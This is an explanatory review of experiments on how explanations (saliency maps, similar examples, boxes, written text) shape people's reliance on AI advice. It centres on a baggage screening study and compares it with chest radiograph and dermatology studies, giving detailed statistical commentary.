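The groups that got explanations only for hard bags had none for the AI's errors, which were all on easy bags. In the miss conditions, errors came with at most a one-sentence explanation. Participants could therefore see a picture beside a wrong output in only 4 of the 12 explanation conditions, and in 2 of those they had to ask for it.

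### Participants, pay and procedure

Wang and colleagues recruited 281 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned about 20 to each condition. Their average age was 37, and 158 were men and 121 were women. The researchers excluded one person who had agreed with the AI on all three wrong outputs, which they took as a sign of severe inattention or misunderstanding, leaving 280 for analysis.

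Each participant received $8, plus $0.15 for every bag with a correct final answer, for a maximum bonus of $5.85. An answer was correct only if it named every prohibited item in the bag and no others. A miss cost the same $0.15 as a false alarm, although the researchers describe misses as the more serious error in security work. The session took about 29 minutes on average.

The session began with instructions, a tutorial video and a quiz that participants had to pass to continue. They practised on one easy and one hard bag, both with correct AI outputs, and then filled in a trust questionnaire. After the 39 bags they answered the same questionnaire again, and questions about how well they understood the AI, how useful they found it, and how they viewed risks and benefits. They also looked again at the three bags with wrong outputs and judged whether the AI had been right, so that the researchers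 could check whether participants had recognised the errors. Participants received a report of their accuracy on each bag only at the end.

### The pilot study

Before the main experiment, Wang and colleagues ran a pilot with 60 other US residents. Participants with AI help saw 12 correct outputs, then either one error or three, then 12 more correct outputs. The errors were false alarms for some and misses for others. All of these participants could request similar instances, but the pilot did not include saliency maps.

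Another group inspected 27 bags without any AI and got 91.3% right. The researchers took this as evidence that members of the public could do the task after a short tutorial. The group's accuracy was also higher than the 84.7% that participants in the main experiment were later told the AI achieved. The researchers report that the pilot had 30 people per condition and 60 in total, which would make two groups, but they describe more than two.

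The pilot settled three features of the main design:

- **The number of errors.** Three errors in a row reduced agreement with the AI more than a single error did. Agreement returned to its earlier level afterwards in both cases, so the researchers chose three.
- **The choice of bags.** They tried out 54 bags, used the accuracy of people working without AI to confirm which were easy and which hard, and kept 36.
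- **The hard-bags-only rule.** Participants asked for explanations more often on hard bags, which suggested showing explanations automatically on those bags alone.

### Measures

The main measure is agreement, the share of outputs that participants said they agreed with. Agreement in the first and third phases, where every output was correct, gives a_c, the acceptance rate for correct outputs. Agreement in the second phase, where every output was wrong, gives a_w, the acceptance rate for wrong outputs. The estimate of a_c uses 36 bags per person, but the estimate of a_w uses only three.

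The researchers also measured in two ways how people checked the AI. They treated opening a bag as a sign of low confidence, though participants might have doubted either the AI's answer or their own. In the on-request conditions, they also counted how often participants asked for an explanation. They interpreted a request as a possible sign of falling trust while the AI was performing well and of recovering trust while it was making errors, so the number of requests alone is weak evidence about trust.

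Decision accuracy is the share of correct final answers, including those that participants reached by opening the bag. For the trust questionnaire, participants rated 12 statements about the AI, some favourable and some unfavourable, on a seven-point scale.

### The statistical model

Each participant judged 39 bags, and those judgements are not independent, since some people agree with an AI more readily than others. Wang and colleagues therefore used a generalised linear mixed model, a form of regression that allows for such differences between people. In simplified form it is

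g(E[y | u]) = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃(X₁ × X₂) + Zu

Here y is the response, such as agreeing or not, and E[y | u] is its expected value for a particular person. For yes/no responses this is a probability, which the function g converts to a scale suitable for regression. The researchers report odds ratios, which is consistent with g being the usual log-odds function. X₁ stands for the experimental factors (the explanation, the kind of error and the rule for showing explanations), and X₂ for the phase. Zu moves each person's baseline up or down.

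The product X₁ × X₂ is a two-way interaction, which allows the effect of a factor to differ between phases. In a simplified case with only the two explanations and the first two phases, X₁ is 0 for similar instances and 1 for the saliency map, and X₂ is 0 in the first phase and 1 during the errors. Switching from similar instances to the saliency map changes the log-odds of accepting an output by b₁ in the first phase and by b₁ + b₃ during the errors. The odds of accepting a wrong output with the saliency map are therefore e^(b₁ + b₃) times the odds with similar instances. If b₃ is zero, the choice of explanation changes the odds of accepting correct and wrong outputs by the same factor.

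The model includes an interaction between each factor and the phase, but none between the factors. It therefore estimates a single difference between saliency maps and similar instances during the errors, across both false alarms and misses and all the rules for showing explanations. It cannot show whether that difference was larger in the conditions where participants saw a picture beside the wrong output.

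The researchers analysed each of the questionnaire's 12 statements separately. They used a version of the model for ordered ratings, in which the time of the questionnaire (before or after the task) replaced the phase.

### Three overlapping groups of participants

No single analysis covers all 280 people. The researchers analysed three groups, each for a different comparison:

- **121 people who saw an explanation on every bag or none at all.** The control groups had no counterpart in the on-request or hard-bags-only conditions, so Wang and colleagues compared them only with people who always saw explanations. This is the only analysis that shows whether an explanation changes behaviour compared with no explanation.
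- **232 people in the explanation conditions.** This group serves to compare the two explanations, the two kinds of error and the three rules for showing explanations. It began with 240 people, but the researchers removed 8 from the on-request conditions who had not chosen to see explanations both before and after the AI's errors.
- **71 people in the on-request conditions.** This group serves to study who asked for explanations and when. It consists of the 79 people assigned to those conditions, minus the same 8.

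The numbers imply that 40 people were in the control groups and 81 always saw explanations. Those 81 are in both the group of 121 and the group of 232, so the two groups' results do not come from independent samples. People were also included in the 232 regardless of what they did during the errors, so someone in an on-request condition could be included without having looked at an explanation for any of the three wrong outputs.

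## The baggage screening experiment: what it found and what follows

Wang and colleagues found that people who saw similar instances agreed with the AI more often and accepted more of its wrong outputs than people who saw saliency maps. The first result comes from the group of 121 people, which includes the control groups, and the second from the group of 232, which does not.

### Agreement with the AI

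The table gives the main comparisons. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two displays had the same effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Participants | Outputs | Odds ratio for agreeing (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation vs similar instances | 121 | All 39 | 0.592 (0.414–0.846) | 0.004 |
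| Saliency map vs similar instances | 121 | All 39 | 0.681 (0.470–0.988) | 0.043 |
| No explanation vs saliency map | 121 | All 39 | – | 0.496 |
| Saliency map vs similar instances | 232 | The 3 errors | 0.300 (0.163–0.555) | 0.0001 |

A ratio below 1 means people agreed with the AI less when shown the first display than when shown the second. Inverting the ratios gives odds of agreement across the whole session that were 1.69 times as high with similar instances as with no explanation, and 1.47 times as high as with saliency maps. The evidence for the advantage over maps is weak because the interval for that ratio almost reaches 1.

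The paper gives only a p-value, 0.496, for the comparison between maps and no explanation. Dividing the first two ratios (0.592 ÷ 0.681) gives an estimated ratio of 0.87, or 1.15 when inverted. Given the p-value, the interval around 1.15 is roughly 0.8 to 1.7. Map users therefore agreed with the AI about as often as people without an explanation, or slightly more often, and the data do not rule out a moderate increase.

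Most participants evidently noticed the errors. Among the 121, the odds of agreeing with the AI were 73 times as high in the first phase as during the errors, and 87 times as high in the last phase, so agreement recovered fully once the AI was right again. Among the 232, agreement fell further with maps than with similar instances, which produced the ratio of 0.300. Whether explanations appeared on every bag, on hard bags only or on request made no significant difference (p = 0.928).

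### The size of the difference during the errors

Converting the ratio of 0.300 to percentages requires an assumed starting rate, and the 73-fold drop in the odds narrows the choice. If a typical participant accepted 90% of correct outputs in the first phase, the odds of acceptance were 9. During the errors they would have been 9 ÷ 72.7 = 0.12, an acceptance rate of 11%. If the participant accepted 95% in the first phase, the rate during the errors would have been 21%. The table applies the ratio of 0.300 to three starting rates in and above the 11–21% range.

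| Wrong outputs accepted with similar instances (assumed) | Wrong outputs accepted with saliency maps | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 7 |
| 20% | 7% | 13 |
| 30% | 11% | 19 |

In the middle row, ten people would see 30 wrong outputs in total and accept six with similar instances or two with saliency maps. The confidence interval for the acceptance rate with maps in that row runs from 4% to 12%. The relative difference in over-reliance is large, but people rejected most of the errors with either explanation.

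When the AI was wrong, similar-instance users also made less accurate final decisions than map users (odds ratio 0.255, 0.112–0.578). For example, if map users gave the right final answer for 95% of these bags, similar-instance users would do so for about 83%. This result adds little independent evidence, because anyone who accepted a wrong output and left the bag closed automatically submitted a wrong answer. It does show that similar-instance users did not make up for their extra agreement by opening those bags.

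Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy over the whole session between people who saw no explanation, saliency maps or similar instances (p-values for the three comparisons were between 0.090 and 0.404). They call this overall accuracy their primary measure of how well person and AI perform together.

### Opening bags and asking for explanations

Participants opened bags to check them at similar rates whether they saw no explanation, saliency maps or similar instances (p = 0.302). In the larger group, the rates also did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation (p = 0.922).

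The kind of error had a much stronger effect. When the AI was wrong, the odds of people opening a bag were 3.4 times as high for false alarms as for misses. If people opened 20% of the bags with a missed item, for example, they would open about 46% of those with a false alarm. Among people who could ask for an explanation, the odds of asking were 30 times as high for false alarms, so a rate of 20% for misses would mean 88% for false alarms. The interval for this ratio is wide, from 12 to 78, but even the lower end is a large effect.

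Wang and colleagues suggest that an alarm, unlike silence, calls for action, and that a false alarm leaves people unsure what the AI had detected, which they then try to resolve. For misses, participants had probably learned during the first 12 bags that asking for an explanation would produce only a sentence. For the easy bags, a simpler reason is that a person who can see a gun the AI missed has nothing left to check, whereas a person looking at a harmless object labelled "knife" may want to make sure.

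The researchers also infer that concrete explanations made people more cautious, since only false alarms could come with a picture. The comparison does not support this, because the type of error changed along with the picture. A better test would compare false alarms with and without a picture, but the researchers report no such result for bag opening.

The rule for showing explanations had smaller effects on checking. In the first phase, the odds of opening a bag were 1.4 times as high for people who saw an explanation on every bag as for people who saw one only on hard bags. During the errors, the odds were 1.7 times as high for people who could request explanations as for people who always saw them. Neither difference persisted into the last phase.

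Participants requested explanations less often as the session went on. The odds of a request were 0.43 times as high in the last phase as in the first, which would turn a rate of 50% into 30%. Wang and colleagues take this as a possible sign of reduced trust. But they had proposed that a request could be a sign of falling trust when the AI was performing well, and by that rule fewer requests in the last phase would be a good sign. Participants may also have learned what the explanations looked like, or wanted to save time.

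### Agreement after false alarms and after misses

In the last phase, when the AI was right again, people who had seen misses agreed with it slightly more often than people who had seen false alarms. The odds ratio was 1.209 (1.004–1.458), equivalent to a rise from 90% to 91.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that seeing a concrete explanation for an error reduces later compliance.

Another possible reason, which follows from Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, is that false alarms mainly make people doubt later alarms, while misses mainly make them doubt later clearances. Two-thirds of the correct outputs in the experiment were alarms, so the last phase contained about 16 alarms and 8 clearances. Even if false alarms reduced agreement with alarms as much as misses reduced agreement with clearances, false alarms would lower the combined agreement rate more. Reporting agreement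 separately for flagged and cleared bags would show whether this happened.

### Trust ratings

Participants rated the AI more favourably after the session than before on 11 of the 12 statements in the trust questionnaire, despite the errors. Their ratings did not change significantly on the other statement, that the AI behaves in an underhanded manner.

Ratings from map users and similar-instance users differed significantly on only one statement, "I am familiar with the AI". Ratings were similar beforehand, but afterwards map users had 2.9 times the odds of giving a higher rating than similar-instance users. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows how the AI weighs parts of an image, which suits people's habit of looking for causes. One significant difference among 12 statements is weak support for that explanation.

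People who had seen misses rated the AI as having more integrity and being less harmful than people who had seen false alarms did, although a miss is the more dangerous error at a checkpoint. The researchers suggest that the pictures shown with false alarms drew attention to the AI's limitations. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for bag opening, because only false alarms could come with a picture.

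Participants' ratings also depended on when explanations were shown. People who could request explanations reported more confidence and trust in the AI than people who saw one on every bag, and rated it as more dependable. People who saw explanations only on hard bags also rated the AI as more dependable than people who always saw them did, but as more harmful than people who could request them did. Wang and colleagues suggest that constant explanations tire people under time pressure, or make the AI's flaws more noticeable.

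These differences in trust did not appear in behaviour, since agreement was almost the same under all three rules. Some of the differences may also be due to chance. With 12 statements and three experimental factors, one or two significant results would be likely even if none of the factors had any effect, and the paper describes no correction for the number of tests.

### Possible reasons for the difference between maps and examples

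Wang and colleagues suggest that similar instances encourage agreement partly because people readily reason by analogy. They cite the theory of case-based reasoning, which holds that people interpret a new situation by recalling similar earlier ones and adapting what worked. A label that comes with two familiar-looking examples may therefore feel well supported, which would make people more likely to accept it whether it is correct or wrong.

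The researchers add that the increase in agreement did not appear among people who requested explanations, perhaps because examples need constant repetition to have this effect. But the difference during the errors came from a group in which about two-thirds of people did not automatically see an explanation for every bag. If repetition were essential, the effect would probably have been weaker in that group.

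The researchers propose two mechanisms for the errors. A saliency map may have shown people that the AI had based its answer on the wrong part of the bag. Similar instances may have created false confidence, because both examples always came from the class the AI had named. Examples helped people judge the AI in earlier experiments with mushrooms and leaves, but those examples came from several classes, which makes a mismatch easier to see.

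Neither mechanism could operate in most of the explanation conditions, because only a third of them allowed a picture beside a wrong output. Some arithmetic shows what this implies if the pictures beside the errors caused the whole difference:

1. Suppose that overall acceptance of wrong outputs was 20% with similar instances and 7% with maps, as in the middle row of the earlier table. Suppose also that all conditions were the same size, and that people with no picture beside the errors accepted them equally often whichever explanation they had seen before.
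2. In the extreme case, nobody with a map beside a false alarm accepted it. The other two-thirds of map users must then have accepted 10.5% to give 7% overall. This is the highest possible rate for people without a picture.
3. If two-thirds of similar-instance users also accepted 10.5%, the remaining third must have accepted 39% to give 20% overall.

On these assumptions, examples raised acceptance of false alarms by at least 28 percentage points, while maps lowered it by at most 10.5 points. Starting from 10% and 3% gives the same pattern. If the pictures were responsible, most of the difference came from examples making false alarms convincing rather than from maps exposing them. This favours the explanation based on same-class examples.

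The difference could also have arisen earlier. During the first 12 bags, people in the similar-instances conditions repeatedly saw examples that matched the object in the bag, which may have made them less critical of what came next. The explanations also used different wording for cleared bags, so the sentence beside a miss might have had an effect. Separating these possibilities would require a three-way interaction between explanation, phase and kind of error in the statistical model. Wang and colleagues found that people agreed with false alarms and misses to a similar extent, but this does not settle the question, because one type of explanation could have raised acceptance of false alarms while the other lowered it.

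They give two further reasons why their results differ from those with mushrooms and leaves. First, most people already know what knives and scissors look like, so examples may be more useful for unfamiliar categories. This could explain why examples didn't help, but not why people who saw them accepted more errors. Second, screening requires people to locate an object in a cluttered image, where a highlight should be especially useful, while identifying a mushroom depends more on its overall appearance. If that were right, people who saw maps should have done better than people who saw no explanation, but the experiment found no significant difference between them in agreement or accuracy.

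The researchers also mention that participants in one of the mushroom experiments saw maps and examples together. The benefits in that experiment may therefore depend on the combination, which the baggage experiment did not test.

### The missing comparison during the errors

Wang and colleagues conclude that similar instances could lead to over-reliance when the AI is wrong, while saliency maps promote a more cautious approach. The ratio of 0.300 cannot establish both claims, because it only compares the two explanations. It would be the same whether only the maps reduced acceptance of errors or only the examples increased it. Telling which happened requires knowing how often people accepted the same errors without an explanation.

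The group of 121 includes such people. In that group, the researchers found no significant interaction between explanation and phase (p = 0.203), so they could not show that an explanation's effect depended on whether the AI was right. This is not good evidence that the effect was constant. About 40 people saw each of the three displays, and each person saw three wrong outputs, so each rate for wrong outputs is based on roughly 120 answers, most of them rejections.

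The overall result in the same group, that similar instances raised agreement above no explanation, is also hard to interpret because it may depend heavily on three incorrect outputs. SAS, the statistics program the researchers used, by default gives each phase equal weight when it averages over phases. If they used this default, the three errors counted for a third of the result, even though 36 of the 39 outputs were correct.

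The apparent advantage of similar instances over maps could consist entirely of extra agreement with wrong outputs. If the two differed only during the errors, with the odds ratio of 0.300 found in the larger group, and were equal in the other two phases, the log-odds differences would be −1.20, 0 and 0. Their average is −0.40, an odds ratio of 0.67, which is close to the reported ratio of 0.681 across all phases. The match may be a coincidence, because the two figures come from different though overlapping groups.

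The same question applies to similar instances and no explanation. The table shows two ways to apply the reported ratio if people without an explanation accepted 90% of correct outputs and 11% of wrong ones.

| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation (assumed) | 90% | 11% |
| Similar instances, if they had the same effect in every phase | 94% | 17% |
| Similar instances, if they had an effect only during the errors | 90% | 37% |

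Under the team accuracy formula, the even effect in the middle row would make people more accurate with any AI that is right more than about 62% of the time. The effect in the last row would make them less accurate with any AI that makes errors. That effect is an extreme case, because one so lopsided would probably have produced a significant interaction even with only 121 people. The true effect may lie between the two, but it can't be calculated from the published ratios.

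The paper's summaries reflect this uncertainty. Wang and colleagues advise designers that similar instances increase agreement when the AI is right, but in their conclusion they describe trust and accuracy with the two explanations as comparable in that case. They also write that seeing explanations increases compliance, which their results support for similar instances but not for saliency maps.

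### The small number of errors

Each person saw only three wrong outputs, one right after another. Someone who caught the first was probably more suspicious of the next two, so the three answers are weaker evidence about over-reliance than answers to three errors spread over the session would be.

The experiment also used only six images for the errors, three of harmless bags for the false alarms and three of bags with prohibited items for the misses. Everyone in the false-alarm conditions who saw a map beside an error saw it on the same three bags. A single image could have strongly influenced the result if its map highlighted an obviously harmless object, or if its pair of examples looked very like the object in the bag. The statistical model allows for differences between people but not between images, so its p-values indicate whether the results would extend to other people viewing these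 six bags, but not to other bags.

About 20 people took part in each condition. Wang and colleagues defend this number by pointing out that factorial designs, which vary several things at once, can detect effects with few people per condition. This is true for an effect that is similar in all conditions, because every participant then contributes to the comparison, but not for an effect confined to the few conditions with a picture beside the error.

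The researchers excluded one participant for agreeing with all three wrong outputs. That is the clearest possible case of over-reliance, the behaviour under study. The exclusion probably had little effect on the numbers. If about 116 people saw each explanation and accepted 20% and 7% of the errors, returning this person to the similar-instances group would move the odds ratio from about 0.30 to 0.28, and returning them to the map group would move it to 0.33. Returning them to a control group would not change it.

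The researchers removed 8 of the 240 participants because they had not asked for explanations both before and after the errors. Excluding people for what they did after random assignment could also have made the groups less comparable, but removing so few is unlikely to account for the main result.

### From the experiment to a checkpoint

Wang and colleagues acknowledge several differences between their simulation and real screening. The most important may be how often bags contained a prohibited item. Prohibited items were in 62% of bags in the false-alarm conditions and 69% in the miss conditions, whereas almost all bags at an airport are harmless. The researchers note that this higher rate could have changed how vigilant people were, how they made decisions and how they responded to the AI.

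The rarity of real threats also lowers the share of alarms that are correct. As an invented example, suppose 20 of 10,000 bags contain a threat, and a detector finds 18 of them but also flags 2% of the harmless bags. That makes about 200 false alarms, so about 8% of all alarms are correct. In the experiment, 89% or 100% were correct. Officers who mostly see false alarms would probably accept far fewer alarms, and an explanation might affect them differently.

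More agreement can be beneficial here. If similar instances raised acceptance from 90% to 94% for correct alarms and from 11% to 17% for false ones, they would do more good than harm on flagged bags as long as a miss was more than about 18 times as harmful as a needless search. Many security managers would agree that a miss is that much worse. But if similar instances raised only the acceptance of false alarms, they would add searches without finding any more threats. The uncertainty about whether they raise acceptance of correct outputs therefore matters as much in practice as the difference in acceptance of incorrect ones.

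The errors were also deliberately easy to spot, but Wang and colleagues point out that real systems may be more likely to fail on difficult images. When people cannot see the answer for themselves, they have to depend more on the AI and its explanation, so over-reliance could be much greater than in this experiment. The researchers suggest that people might also forgive errors on difficult images more readily. They also warn that 12 correct outputs at the start may have made participants too trusting before the first error.

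They advise providing explanations when people ask for them and on difficult images, rather than all the time. The trust ratings give this some support, but agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the three rules. They also recommend showing the AI's confidence where errors are hard to detect, training staff to expect failures and reminding them periodically of the AI's limitations. The experiment tested none of these measures. Confidence scores are also risky, because Behzad and colleagues found that a high score made people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

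Members of the public may also respond differently from trained officers. Wang and colleagues expect officers to be more sceptical of an AI, to have firmer ideas about what makes an explanation useful, and to react more strongly to misses because they know the consequences. They have begun a field study to check their findings with officers of the Transportation Security Administration, the agency that screens passengers at US airports. As of December 2025, one researcher's publication list included the baggage experiment but no study with security officers (Zhao, 2025).

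A related project at Arizona State University, where most of the researchers work, is also preparing tests at airports. The Department of Homeland Security funds it through the university's Center for Accelerating Operational Efficiency (CAOE), which describes the project in *CHIMERAS*. Nancy Cooke, a professor of human systems engineering, and the doctoral student Myke Cohen lead the project. They are studying baggage screening and the matching of travellers' faces to documents, and they vary both the explanations and whether the person or the AI decides first. Varying the order could show how often people who agree with the AI would have made the same decision alone, which the baggage experiment could not measure for individual participants.

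The project collects data from online participants and expert users, and plans in-person tests at airports in later phases. CAOE reports that some AI models in earlier studies performed worse than security officers, so the team is improving the models to at least match human performance. Explanations that encourage agreement are riskier with a weaker model, because an officer persuaded to accept its answer is more likely to replace a correct judgement with the AI's mistake.

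## Chest radiographs: highlighted regions against comparison images

Physicians reading chest radiographs made better use of correct AI advice when a box marked the relevant region than when the advice came with a comparison image. This result is almost the reverse of the baggage experiment, in which similar instances raised agreement and saliency maps made no significant difference. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the radiograph study. A team based at Johns Hopkins University ran it online in 2022, with computer scientist Chien-Ming Huang and radiologist Paul Yi as senior authors.

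### Eight cases with a simulated AI

Of the 220 physicians, 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors read chest radiographs without specialising in them. Three-quarters were residents (doctors still in specialist training), and the median experience was three years.

Each physician judged eight cases with "ChestAId", a simulated AI that the researchers presented as comparable to experts. For each case, physicians read a short clinical history, opened the radiograph and asked for the AI's advice when ready. They could then accept its diagnosis, edit it or replace it with their own. Physicians did not have to record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the data cannot show who changed their mind.

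The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of two kinds of explanation. "Local" explanations put a box around the part of the radiograph that supposedly led to the diagnosis. "Global" explanations showed another patient's radiograph as a typical example of the diagnosis, with a sentence saying that the AI had found the two images similar. Three radiologists on the team, not a classifier, made both kinds by hand. No group saw the advice without an explanation.

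The advice was correct on six randomly chosen cases and wrong on the other two. The researchers had prepared a right and a wrong diagnosis for every radiograph. For one patient, some physicians read the correct diagnosis, pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung), while others read that the patient had pneumonia. This design allows a comparison of right and wrong advice on the same images, which was impossible in the baggage experiment.

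The AI's advice also came with a confidence score, a random whole number between 65% and 94%. The score was as likely to be high for wrong advice as for correct advice, so it could not help anyone spot errors. When it was 80% or above, the boxes were tighter and the comparison images showed cases that were more typical of the disease. An effect of high confidence in this study could therefore come from the score itself or from the clearer explanations.

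### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

| AI advice | Right diagnosis with a box | Right diagnosis with a comparison image | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | +7.5 |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) | −2.5 |

When the advice was correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were about 2.4 times as high with boxes as with comparison images, a clearly statistically significant difference. When the advice was wrong, the difference was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

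These percentages measure accuracy, which only approximates compliance. With correct advice, accuracy slightly overstates a_c, the share of correct outputs accepted, because a physician could ignore the advice and still reach the same diagnosis. With wrong advice, a physician could reject the AI's diagnosis and choose another wrong one, so a_w, the share of wrong outputs accepted, was at most 76% with boxes and 74% with comparison images.

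Even so, the advice strongly influenced physicians. On the same eight radiographs, about nine in ten diagnoses were right after correct advice and about one in four after wrong advice. Participants in the baggage experiment rejected most of the AI's errors, but those errors were designed to be easy to see.

Boxes are better for almost any AI worth using. If p is the AI's accuracy, they change the physicians' accuracy by 0.075p − 0.025(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 0.25. The figure for wrong advice is uncertain, and the p-value is compatible with accuracy as low as about 14% with boxes. Even then, boxes would be better for an AI that is right more than about 60% of the time, as long as all mistakes are equally serious.

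The benefit varied by case. When the advice was correct, boxes raised accuracy from 80% to 97% for a hiatus hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) and from 46% to 64% for a rib fracture. On the other six cases combined, accuracy was 97% with boxes and 93% with comparison images. A box probably helps most when the abnormality is easy to overlook, because an image of another patient's broken rib does not show which rib to look at.

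In one case, the AI reported pneumonia on a normal radiograph, an error similar to a false alarm at the baggage checkpoint. Physicians answered correctly in 11 of 28 readings with a comparison image and in 6 of 28 with a box. There were too few readings to establish a difference, but the direction is opposite to the baggage result, where people shown similar instances caught fewer errors.

### Radiologists and other physicians

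When the AI's advice was correct, the advantage of boxes depended on the physician's specialty and the AI's stated confidence. The table gives the odds of a correct diagnosis with a box relative to a comparison image.

| | High stated confidence | Low stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 1.8 (not significant) | 3.1 |
| Other physicians | 5.1 | 1.1 (not significant) |

The researchers suggest that non-radiologists were especially swayed by boxes shown with high confidence, while radiologists were especially sceptical of comparison images shown with low confidence. The evidence is stronger for the non-radiologists, whose two ratios are far apart. The radiologists' ratios both favour boxes and may not really differ. Since low confidence also came with a subtler comparison image, radiologists may have been reacting to a less helpful picture rather than to the confidence score beside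 it.

Radiologists were better than the other physicians at recognising bad advice. On a usefulness scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.2 points higher than wrong advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.4 points higher. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on these ratings or on physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses, but it did affect what they diagnosed.

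### Speed as a measure of trust

The researchers also calculated a score called "simple trust", meant to measure how much people followed the AI without checking it. It is the percentage of agreement with the advice, or of departure from it (counted as negative), divided by the seconds spent considering the advice. Full agreement after 20 seconds gives 100 ÷ 20 = 5, and full agreement after 10 seconds gives 10. Complete disagreement after 10 seconds gives −10. Slow decisions give scores near zero, whether people agree or disagree with the advice.

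Simple trust was higher with boxes than with comparison images (β = 1.32, p = 0.048 after adjustment for multiple tests). The difference was almost the same for correct advice (1.37) and wrong advice (1.32). RSNA reports that Huang warned that such trust has both benefits and drawbacks, because it risks over-reliance.

But the score can rise because physicians decide faster, even if they accept no more errors. Physicians spent an average of 19.6 seconds on wrong advice with a box and 23.5 seconds with a comparison image. If 75% of physicians in both groups followed the wrong advice, the score would be (75 − 25) ÷ 19.6 ≈ 2.6 with boxes and (75 − 25) ÷ 23.5 ≈ 2.1 with comparison images. Some of the extra time may be spent inspecting the second radiograph. The accuracy figures are a better measure of over-reliance, and they show a great deal of it with both explanations but no clear difference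 between them.

### Why the result differs from the baggage experiment

Familiarity with the category is not enough to explain why examples affected the two groups differently. The physicians had medical training, and someone who already knows what pneumonia looks like may learn little from another example of it. But the baggage participants, who had only a short tutorial, also knew what knives and scissors look like, and examples still raised their agreement.

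The highlights also differed in quality. A radiologist who knows the right diagnosis can draw a box exactly around the abnormality. Computed maps are less dependable, and in Miao and colleagues' tests they often peaked outside the prohibited item. A classifier's map would therefore probably raise acceptance of correct advice by less than an expert's box does.

The studies also used different kinds of examples. The baggage software picked objects that resembled the one in the bag, whereas the radiologists chose an image to represent the diagnosis. A textbook pneumonia may look quite different from a particular patient's, so the comparison could make correct advice seem doubtful. The baggage participants also saw single objects, while the physicians had to find the relevant part of a whole radiograph.

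In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used computed maps and retrieved examples, as the baggage experiment did, and found a small difference in the same direction. They asked 623 members of the public whether photographs showed melanoma (a skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI that was right on 10 of them. Some saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, similar images with the predicted label, or an explanation written by a language model.

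| Explanation | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Saliency map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

There were only two possible answers, so each point of accuracy gained when the AI was right, or lost when it was wrong, is a point of added agreement with the AI. Similar images increased agreement more than saliency maps did, by 1.4 points when the AI was right and 1.7 points when it was wrong, but these differences are small enough to be chance. The written explanations had a larger effect, and when the AI was wrong, they reduced accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did.

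Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs, and found that the AI's prediction without an explanation helped them most. In an MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports the lead author's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people may use the explanation to form an opinion. Training did not protect the radiograph readers in this way, since about three-quarters of their diagnoses were wrong when the advice was wrong.

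The skin study suggests that lay people respond to retrieved examples much as participants in the baggage study did. It cannot show whether training, hand-drawn boxes or hand-picked examples reversed the result for radiographs, because the Johns Hopkins team changed all three at once. The radiograph study also had no AI-only condition, which leaves unclear whether the boxes helped the physicians or the comparison images hindered them.

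### Computed maps and written explanations for radiographs

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, used maps from a working classifier. Their 85 participants were medical students and doctors, mostly from Britain and Romania, who had learned to read chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 radiographs with AI advice: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

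The AI named one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants rated the finding as absent, maybe present or definitely present. Because the AI always reported a finding, all its errors were false alarms.

Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they saw only a written explanation, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other three displays. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 6.2 percentage points lower with text alone than with a map alone, and 7.3 points lower than with text and a map together. Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays.

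The effect of a map depended on whether its quality matched that of the advice. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained, on a scale from 1 to 7. A map could score well even when the AI was wrong, for example by highlighting a real abnormality that looked relevant to the mistaken diagnosis. Maps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points when good maps accompanied wrong advice, which misled people, or poor maps accompanied correct advice, which discouraged people from following it.

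When quality and correctness matched, showing text and map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. This benefit remained after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran, though some of their other results did not.

These findings expose a weakness in the hand-drawn boxes. A radiologist drawing a box to support a wrong diagnosis has to choose a region that looks plausible, and wrong advice paired with a plausible region is what misled people here. A computed map might have highlighted something irrelevant and revealed the error. The Johns Hopkins experiment may therefore have exaggerated how much highlights help when advice is correct, and removed the best chance for highlights to expose wrong advice.

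Participants' opinions of the displays poorly predicted how useful the displays were. On average, participants ranked saliency maps worst, below no explanation, and 41% put them last. They also judged the AI to be 17% less accurate with maps than with text, although Kayser and colleagues had made it equally accurate in both cases.

### Glances between the advice and the radiograph

Boxes made physicians decide faster, but directing people to a region can also make them look longer. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 56 medical students and doctors as they judged whether radiographs showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was right on 18 of the 24 images. Half the participants could open an "evidence card" that named a region to check and described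 signs to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the edge of the lung. The card had no heatmap or example image.

When the advice was wrong, participants with access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the radiograph 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 for those without it. They also looked at the radiograph for longer, 5.1 seconds against 4.3. The share of their time spent on the radiograph hardly changed, so they took longer over the whole decision.

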